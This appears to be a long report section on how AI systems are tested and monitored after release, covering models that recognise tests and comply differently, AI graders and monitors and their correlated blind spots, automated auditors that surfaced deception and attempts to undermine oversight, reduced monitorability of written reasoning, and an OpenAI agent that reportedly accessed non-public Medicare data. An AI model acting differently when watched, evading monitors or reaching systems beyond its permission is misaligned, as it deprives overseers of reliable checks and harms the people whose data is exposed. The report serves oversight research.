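Sceptics can point to models that behave much the same whether or not they believe they are being watched. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of 25 models in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness of being tested in most of the freely available models it placed in scenarios designed to tempt them into misconduct. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found very little stated awareness in tests where models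 could exploit loopholes, but adds that models are probably sometimes aware without showing it.

The two sides may partly be measuring different things. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* found that awareness of being tested significantly affected safety behaviour, but differently from model to model. The effect also depends on what the model thinks is being tested. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the model Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its limits. An average over both kinds of awareness could show no effect even if each had a large one.

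Recognising a test therefore seems to change how some models behave on some tests, most clearly those that check whether a model will help with misuse. The size of the effect in other settings is unknown. Test recognition is a greater concern for a bank that relies on tests to show that its agent will refuse to help with fraud than for a benefits office that is worried about its assistant getting rules wrong. A model has little to gain from answering a factual question differently in a test, so the benefits office has more reason to worry that the test questions don't represent real ones.

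More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. Li and colleagues took real conversations and had the model under test rewrite its side of the last few exchanges. Even after it had replaced nine messages, the conversations still showed differences linked to the model that originally took part. Li and colleagues recommend that developers report how recognisable each safety test is alongside its results. If privacy law allows it, a hospital or agency may be able to build more convincing tests than a developer can by using its own records of what patients or claimants ask.

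A realistic test of an agent can also do damage if the test is not properly contained. In 2026 some tests reached live outside systems, so developers halted evaluations. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own behaviour to "low", up from "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

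## Can monitoring after release catch failures in time?

No practical number of tests can rule out rare failures, and some models behave differently when tested, so some failures will appear only after hospitals, banks and agencies start using the systems. To catch them, someone has to record what the system does, choose which records to check, compare them with the correct answers, raise an alert when the results look wrong, review the alert and correct the system. If any of these steps fails, the harm can continue.

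### What practitioners find difficult

The broadest evidence on where monitoring breaks down is NIST AI 800-4 (March 2026), the report that sets out the six categories of monitoring. Rao and colleagues held their three workshops online in April and May 2025: one for staff of federal agencies, one for invited outside experts and a larger one for members of a NIST consortium. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten agencies took part. (The attendance figures for the separate workshops add up to 216, although the report gives a total of over 250.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team did the same with excerpts from the 87 papers. Five obstacles affected every kind of monitoring:

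- Deployers have no trusted standards for what to measure or how, and a measure that suits one use may not suit another.
- They can see little of how the model works, and its developer can see little of how customers use it.
- Suppliers release new versions and features faster than deployers can adapt their checks.
- Companies compete on speed and have little to gain from publishing their failures.
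- Monitoring costs money and computing power, and it needs experts who are hard to hire.

Rao and colleagues recorded experts' views. They did not measure how often monitoring misses a failure or how long discovery takes, and did not break their findings down by sector. Their literature search ended in June 2025, so it covers few of the agents companies have deployed since.

### From log to correction

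An organisation can investigate only what it has recorded. The model, the document store and the filters in one product may run on different companies' computers, and each company may keep its own log. Workshop participants found it difficult to combine such logs. Sometimes the employer has no log, for example when staff put work questions to an AI service through a personal account. Logs also contain personal data, so a supplier may have no legal right to share them without consent.

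People can read only a few of the records, so they usually take a sample. A random sample gives a fair estimate of overall accuracy but can easily miss a narrow failure. In the invented benefits case, the wrong advice about medical travel affected 0.6% of conversations, so a random sample of 100 has about a 55% chance of including no affected conversations. If the agency read twenty conversations about travelling to a doctor, it would soon notice that the assistant never asks about age or disability, but someone would first have to suspect a problem with that topic. Asking users for feedback doesn't produce a fair sample. One workshop participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

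Comparing the sample with the correct answers is often the hardest step. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and a hospital may never learn the right diagnosis if the patient goes elsewhere. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work that describes correct answers after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Even without correct answers, deployers can look for indirect signs of drift, a change in performance over time, by checking whether this month's questions differ from last month's. But unfamiliar questions don't always lead to worse answers, and answers can get worse while the questions stay the same, as they did when the laboratory replaced the model behind the benefits assistant.

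An alert requires a baseline and a threshold, and workshop participants reported that deployers often lacked both. Even a developer can find it hard to tell a fault from ordinary variation. Between August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's computing infrastructure intermittently made its Claude models' answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that users began to complain in early August, but their complaints resembled the usual feedback until they became more frequent and persistent late in the month. The company's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited when engineers could read users' conversations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

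After an alert, reviewers have to find the cause. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained for six weeks that its work had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three unrelated changes to the product affected different users at different times, so people described different symptoms. One change was meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The models were not at fault, so a test of the model alone would have found nothing wrong.

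The organisation that finds a fault often can't fix it. A hospital can't retrain its supplier's model, and nobody can recall a model that the public has already downloaded. Restoring an earlier version also doesn't help people the faulty one has already misled. The benefits agency could not trace its misled claimants because they never logged in.

Monitoring works faster when users can recognise the fault, and people notice flattery far more readily than a mistake about benefit rules. In 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT, which flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Tests before release and a small user trial had generally looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began to correct the behaviour soon after launch (Willison, 2025).

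### How many cases it takes to detect a fall in accuracy

Suppose a hospital's assistant drafts discharge letters with 95% accuracy, and an update lowers this to 93%. Errors have become 40% more common, but the change is hard to see in a sample. Suppose the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size, which statisticians call 80% power, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of letters it has to check is

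n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.95 × 0.05 + 0.93 × 0.07) / (0.95 − 0.93)² ≈ 2,200

from before the update and as many again from after it. The 1.96 corresponds to the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 to the power. The middle term measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, a one-point fall would take about 8,100 letters in each period, but a five-point fall would take only about 430.

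A hospital that checks 100 letters a month would need 22 months after the update to collect 2,200. If its supplier changed the model again before then, the hospital would have to start over. It could instead run a smaller comparison every month and hope to catch a large fall early. But if each comparison had a 5% risk of a false alarm and the results were independent, the hospital would have about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

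Failures that affect small groups take even longer to detect. If elderly and disabled claimants make up 1% of the benefits assistant's users, the agency would need about 220,000 randomly chosen conversations to collect 2,200 of theirs, which is more than seven months of traffic. The agency could sample these claimants separately, but only if it knew who they were.

Deployers can avoid much of the wait by running the same cases through the old and new versions, if the supplier still offers the old one. This comparison can detect a change in the model, but a hospital can detect a change in its patients only from current records.

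### Rare harms and false alarms

Some organisations have far more records than they need but very few that contain the harm they are looking for. Take a service with a million interactions a day, of which 100 are harmful. An automatic detector, which may itself be an AI monitor, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The detector seems accurate, but it produces:

- 0.90 × 100 = 90 true alerts;
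- 0.01 × 999,900 ≈ 10,000 false ones.

Fewer than one in a hundred alerts points to an actual harmful interaction. Spending two minutes on each alert would take about 336 hours a day, the work of 42 people on eight-hour shifts, and ten harmful interactions would still go undetected.

Most of the alerts are false because the harm is so rare. In the benefits example, an AI monitor with the same error rates was right in one of every three flags, because wrong answers made up 0.6% of conversations, compared with 0.01% for the harm in the larger service. For half of the larger service's alerts to be real, the detector would have to flag only about 0.01% of harmless interactions, a hundredth of its current rate. Raising the threshold usually removes some of the false alerts but also makes the detector miss more of the harm.

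Too many false alarms can also undo the benefit of true ones. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how AI systems use warnings from software-checking tools, cites research that found people often stop using an aid altogether because of false alarms.

Grouping alerts before reading them can speed up review when many harmful interactions resemble each other, but it doesn't help with isolated harms. If 60 of the 90 true alerts come from one user's repeated fraud attempts, or from one wrong rule, a reviewer who groups the alerts first may find the pattern within an hour.

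### People as monitors

Many organisations rely on human oversight, in which a person reviews, approves or corrects what the system does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three forms. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, a person "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and a person "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews overall results.

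Having people approve each decision becomes impractical at high volume. Even at ten seconds each, reviewing a million decisions a day would occupy about 350 people full time, and ten seconds is hardly enough to read a paragraph. A trading agent can also finish a series of trades before anyone has read the first. People who step in only when something looks wrong depend on alerts, so they face the false-alarm problem. Those who review overall results need enough cases with known outcomes.

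Even people who have time to check may defer to the system, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system did not flag. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI answers critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

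Physicians who received chatbot recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations contained errors in three of the six cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Because the scores average all six cases, the loss on the three faulty cases was about 28 points if the others were unaffected. Only about 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on physicians who read the errors was probably larger.

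The trial was small and used fictitious patients, and its AI advice was wrong half the time, a rate few hospitals would accept. It had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether physicians would do better without the chatbot. It does show that training in AI and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to protect physicians from its errors. The researchers wrote those errors themselves, so the finding does not depend on the quality of ChatGPT-4o, which is now an old model.

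Experience seems to help radiologists catch wrong AI suggestions, though even very experienced ones can be seriously misled. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

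Other studies have found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers may have just wanted to finish quickly. The four that found no bias all gave experts tasks that matched their work. The results for the physicians and radiologists suggest that expertise does not fully protect against automation bias, but studies of online workers probably exaggerate how often a nurse or loan officer would defer to an AI system.

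How many errors reviewers correct also depends on the effort involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a labelling task and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. A caseworker will probably let more errors through if approving a letter takes one click but changing it means filling in a form.

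Better design can reduce the bias. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI system if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial of similar design, in which 72 trained physicians worked with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw the chatbot's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, calculated from three other AI models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), but its better checking depended on those other models to flag where errors were likely.

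A deployer therefore needs to measure its reviewers as well as its AI system. One way is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. Good results in one month may not last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of judges in Kentucky who at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back towards their previous habits.

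### Incident reports and their dependence on the news

Incident reporting lets one organisation learn from another's failures. Rao and colleagues name three public collections: the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the Partnership on AI's AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. Each database uses its own criteria, according to work they cite, and the term "AI incident" has no settled definition. Developers, deployers and users also have no shared central body to report to.

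One workshop participant complained that incidents "are so dependent on news coverage". Reporters are more likely to hear about a chatbot that insults a customer than about one that misstates a deduction. Reports may rise from one year to the next because AI did more harm, more people used it, or more journalists wrote about it. Fifty reported failures of a medical chatbot could come from a thousand conversations or a billion, so the number of reports doesn't give a failure rate without a figure for how often people used the system.

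Some harm produces no identifiable incident. If an assistant costs each of 10,000 claimants a small part of their benefit, each case may look normal. People who notice harm may not report it if the reporting process is burdensome or they don't know there is one. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to stay quiet. A legal duty to report could change their incentives, but companies can report only the harm they have found.

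A 2026 breach of an Australian government website shows how long it can take to find and report a failure. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The dates come from documents tabled in parliament and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs, and the company emailed the agency that operates Medicare on 10 September. The agency's security team found the email the next day, almost 36 hours after it arrived.

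OpenAI emailed the agency 83 days after the breach. It had found the breach within 54 days, then waited at least 29 more before telling the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government's own systems had not detected the breach, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation would examine why.

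OpenAI has since shortened the delay. It added real-time monitoring of models during tests and told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*. This is only one case, and the company was already under public scrutiny at the time. Reviewing old records also costs far more than most deployers could pay. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models help review about 50 petabytes of data.

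### How far aviation and medicines are a precedent

Defenders of monitoring can reply that other industries also began with weak reporting. Doctors prescribed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, for several years before its maker withdrew it in 1961. In 1964 Britain set up a national scheme for doctors to report suspected side effects. In 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain near Washington. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake weeks earlier and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. Two years later the United States opened a confidential reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

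The comparison holds best where trained staff use the AI system and can recognise its mistakes. A nurse who catches a wrong dose in a drafted letter is in much the same position as a pilot after a near miss. She is more likely to report it if the report cannot be used against her and will reach other hospitals that use the same product. Hospitals already have a channel for reporting faults in medical devices, and banks have long experience of tracing suspicious payments. Rao and colleagues cite the suggestion that other fields may already have useful methods under different names.

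It is weaker for products that change every few months. Aviation authorities also know how many flights take place, so they can turn reports into rates. AI developers and deployers have similar figures for their own systems and could share them without revealing what anyone typed.

Monitoring that relies on complaints misses failures that the people harmed can't detect. Medicine has the same problem when a drug slightly raises the risk of a common illness, because a doctor who sees one more heart attack has no reason to blame the drug. Researchers find such effects by linking prescriptions to later hospital records and comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not. For an AI assistant that advises people on benefits, the equivalent would be a reference number that claimants copy from the conversation onto the application form. The agency could then compare the forms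 of people who received different advice, even if none of them complained.

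## Can AI systems do the testing and monitoring?

Developers already use AI systems to check other AI systems in three ways. An AI grader marks another system's answers. An automated auditor runs a whole test by making up situations, talking to the model and following up on what it does. An AI monitor reads records of a system in use and flags problems. All three save expert time, but their value depends on which errors they miss.

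### AI graders

A grader usually receives a question, an answer and some criteria. In HealthBench, for example, a model marks health advice against criteria that physicians wrote. Evaluators validate a grader by having experts mark some of the same answers, then counting how often the grader agrees with the experts.

The raw percentage can mislead. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time. A grader that marks every answer correct without reading it will agree with the experts 95% of the time and catch no errors. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

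κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side awards each mark. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. The grader that reads nothing has a κ of 0, because p_o and p_e are both 0.95.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models as graders and collected about 541,000 judgements. On MT-Bench, where the grader picks the better of two chatbot answers, the top grader matched people's choices 85% of the time, but its κ, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.51. Chance does not seem to explain the whole gap, because the percentage leaves out pairs that people called a tie and κ apparently includes them. Graders did better on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, though their κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. One model ranked fifth on MT-Bench but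 near the bottom on JudgeBench, so a hospital can't assume that a grader that judges chat well will also judge discharge letters well.

Low agreement between a grader and experts may also reflect disagreement among the experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a grader compared pairs of AI-written research reports and matched an individual expert's choice 68% of the time, while two experts matched each other only 58% of the time. The test used ten pairs, too few to show that the grader was better than an expert, but it shows why evaluators should also measure how often experts agree with each other.

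Researchers have no settled standard for how much agreement is enough. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a grader with four legal experts on 50 court cases and described a κ of 0.45 as "substantial agreement". Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80, on a closely related scale, for scores used to decide whether a system goes into use. He surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents, and 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

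Graders also have biases that repeating the same test will not reveal. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the small model Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts each time, but it chose the answer in one of the two positions on the page about 69% of the time. Several leading models had almost no such bias. A preference for longer answers, which had been a large problem in studies of 2023 models, had nearly disappeared. These results cover only English text and one set of instructions, and the researchers switched off the written reasoning of several models, which may have changed their verdicts.

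Some AI graders recognise and prefer text they wrote, according to research cited in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on an AI dental-hygiene coach. Health researchers rarely check for such problems. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) identifies bias testing as the largest gap in how they validate AI graders, and reports that the median study used two human evaluators.

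### Automated auditors

Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, starts from a researcher's short description of what to investigate. An auditing model then plays the user, builds a simulated setting and invents the results of any software tools the tested model uses. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that a trial of 14 leading models, using 111 such descriptions, produced examples of deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the simulations harder for models to recognise as tests.

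Petri can test far more situations than a human team could write by hand but, like human red teaming, it does not measure how common a failure is in ordinary use. It is also hard to estimate how many failures Petri misses from the number it finds, since nobody has a complete list of a model's faults.

Researchers can measure how many faults an AI system misses if experts have already listed them. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested an automated auditor that looks for defects in benchmarks for agents. On one benchmark, experts had found 24 defects. The auditor identified 17 to 20 of them exactly, depending on which model judged the match, and at least 23 when partial matches are counted. That is a good result, but defects in a written test are probably easier to find than faults that a model shows only in rare situations.

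### Automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could also fix faults once they were found. Their "automated alignment researchers", built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and invented facts, in small, freely available models.

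For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had fallen significantly. The agents could see each other's results and build on them.

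On all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Most of the gains held up in Petri audits, and the selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea. These ideas covered seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner caution that the comparison is not direct, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and picking the highest of many noisy results exaggerates how good the winner is. The agents cost about $4 an hour each, compared with $150 for a human researcher, so they can at least produce many candidates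 cheaply for people to refine.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The model trained on this data scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only those ten problems, so it does not show that the two versions were nearly as safe overall.

These results support the argument that AI can speed up safety work, but only where a good test already exists. Without a benchmark for a fault, the agents have no score to improve, and if the benchmark is flawed, they may raise the score without fixing the fault. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when work is hard to check, people and agents may overlook the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that a model is safe.

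The researchers also used AI to watch for cheating. It flagged 2.4% of 1,601 methods, and none of the flagged methods was among those the researchers reported. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the work and confirmed the flags, so the true rate could be higher if it failed to recognize some kinds of cheating. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, so the figure may not apply to agents that are.

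### AI monitors in use

The best figures on an AI monitor in use come from OpenAI, which uses one to check the actions of its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it processed tens of millions of records in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many caused by staff deliberately testing the agents. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. The moderate alerts averaged about seven a day, or fewer than one for every 10,000 records, so people could realistically review them all.

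The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and some they had not. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison can't reveal failures that both they and the monitor missed. The monitor read records after the agents had acted, too late to stop a harmful action. OpenAI produced these figures itself, and they cover only internal coding.

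The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, has also discussed AI that monitors AI. For a bank, the simplest version would compare each payment an agent makes with the customer's instruction. Other monitors also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, which may reveal a mistake or a bad intention sooner. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had lower monitorability, meaning that a monitor can learn less from it. A bank that relies on written reasoning therefore needs to retest its monitor whenever the model changes, and still needs to check the payments themselves.

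### Why shared errors matter

Suppose a system errs in 5% of cases and its monitor misses 10% of those errors. Then 0.5% of all cases contain an undetected error. If the monitor shares the system's blind spots and misses half of the errors, the figure rises to 2.5%. In 30,000 conversations, that would mean 750 undetected errors instead of 150.

A monitor could catch 90% of the errors that researchers planted or that other systems made, and still miss half of those made by the system it checks. The relevant miss rate is therefore the one for that monitor on that system's own errors.

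Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions with four options, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had built them. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, because two models that correctly answered a wrongly marked question would count as sharing an error.

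Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable, and showed how this similarity can distort grading. One large Qwen model, grading without an answer key, judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scored with a key, getting 51% right to the small Qwen model's 41%.

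Those models are now old, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and two of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would. If two graders each err in 8% of cases, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time. The worked example's monitor, which misses half of the errors, is therefore plausible. But these graders judged the same answers, and a monitor checking another system's work may share more or fewer errors with that system.

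### Do more checkers help?

Accepting the majority verdict of several models helps less when their errors are correlated. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide roughly as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In Kohli's (2026) *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for independent judges of the same accuracy. By the same measure, human raters provided the equivalent of four to six votes on these and two similar sets of questions. However, the tasks were often ambiguous, and "right" meant agreeing with the majority of 100 people.

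Voting also did poorly in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting did not reliably select the right answer.

AI models may all fail on the same problem more often than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

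Some pairs of models do make different errors. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the error scores of a Claude and a Gemini model over 62 tasks, although the scores of several other models were very closely correlated. Hossain and colleagues found little correlation between the errors of leading models and those of smaller, freely available ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the independent information. But the small models were wrong much more often, and on one of the two datasets the mixed panel was slightly less accurate than a panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

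Giving the monitor the benefit rules may help more than adding another opinion, because the monitor then depends less on what it learnt in training. It can still misread the rules, but a simple program that compares a payment with an instruction does not have the errors a language model picks up in training.

### What a hospital or bank should check first

Norman and colleagues recommend a minimum set of checks for a grader: report κ, swap the order of the answers, repeat the test at least three times and use at least two benchmarks. These checks would expose an inconsistent or biased grader, but they would not show whether it misses errors made by a particular hospital's AI assistant.

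To find out how many errors the AI checker misses, experts at the hospital have to mark a random sample of the assistant's real outputs without seeing the checker's verdicts. If the checker catches all 30 errors in a sample, it probably misses no more than 10% of such errors, by the rule of three. If the assistant errs in 5% of cases, experts would have to mark about 600 outputs to find 30 errors. If the checker misses one, they would need 46 errors, or about 920 outputs, to support the same conclusion. They should also count false alarms and have two experts mark some of the same cases to see how much they agree.

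Dangerous errors need a separate test. If one discharge letter in 1,000 contains a dangerous dose, staff would have to read about 30,000 letters to find 30 such errors, so the hospital would have to plant most of them. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so a good result would show only that the checker catches the kinds of error somebody thought to plant. A bank could run the same test with fraudulent or duplicated payments from its records of past disputes.

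Statistical corrections can reduce the number of cases experts must mark. But Kohli cites a 2025 proof that no correction can cut that number by more than half if the AI grader is no more capable than the system it grades. This limit applies to the proposal to have older, better understood models check newer ones.

Once the checker is in use, experts still need to read a random sample of the outputs it passes. In the worked example, 300 passed outputs would contain one or two errors if the checker missed 10% of errors, and seven or eight if it missed half. At two minutes per output, an expert would need ten hours to read them all, and the hospital or bank would have to repeat this whenever either model changed.

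## Health care: what trials, audits and safety reports show

Researchers in health care have tested some AI systems on exam questions, with members of the public and with patients in clinics, and the exam scores often don't match the results in use. Hospitals also had systems for reporting errors long before they used chatbots, and inspectors have begun to check whether those systems pick up errors that involve AI.

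### From exam questions to trials

The easiest way to test a medical model is with licensing exam questions. MedQA, the most widely used set of medical questions, comes from these exams, and leading models now answer nearly all of them correctly. But exam questions present every relevant fact in one organized paragraph, and patients rarely describe their problems so completely or clearly.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, uses conversations instead of exam questions. The model being tested writes the next reply, and an AI grader marks it against physicians' criteria, each of which adds or subtracts points. A reply to someone with chest pain might gain points for advising an ambulance and lose points for suggesting an antacid first. The score is the points earned as a share of the maximum. This is closer to giving advice than an exam is, but the earlier part of the conversation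 is fixed, and the test doesn't measure what the person would do after reading the reply.

Retrospective tests use the records of real patients. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), freely available models reviewed the medicines of patients in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers counted 178 failures across 148 patients, and failures to reason about the patient's context outnumbered factual errors six to one. A model may correctly describe what a drug does, which is mostly what exams test, and still be wrong about whether it suits a frail patient who already takes eight others.

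In trials, researchers usually randomise clinicians or whole institutions, as *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains. They then have to choose an outcome to measure. The accuracy of the drug listed in a note is easy to trace to the AI system, but patient survival matters more and depends on many other factors.

A 2024 systematic review in the medical journal *JAMA* found that few studies of language models in health care had used real patient data. Larger studies with real clinicians and patients have appeared since but are still rare.

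### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is a randomised study of whether chatbots help people who fall ill at home. It used ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Three doctors agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four others listed the medical conditions worth considering.

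The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 British adults to one of three models or to a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 answers.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
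| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the same models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. Part of the drop from the models' own scores may come from the scoring method, because an answer counted as correct if it included one relevant condition. People listed only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model working alone could list more.

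In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. The models made about two suggestions per conversation, of which a third were correct, and people chose among them hardly better than chance. The advice also depended partly on chance. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

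Neither of the usual substitutes for human testing, exam questions and simulated patients, predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions. The scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly. They also had another model play the patient. The simulated patients' results were only weakly related to real people's choices about care, and unrelated to the conditions real people named. The simulated patients also varied much less than real people. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

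This study is some of the most direct evidence for the critics' main premise, because it compares test scores and human results for the same models on the same conditions. But it covers only three models and ten scenarios, and the participants were paid £2.25 to imagine an illness, whereas someone in pain may describe it more fully.

The models are also old. Data collection ended in October 2024, 16 months before publication, and newer models may be better at asking for missing details. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better. Before relying on simulated patients today, a developer would have to show that they behave like real patients with the current model.

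### Emergencies in a consumer chatbot

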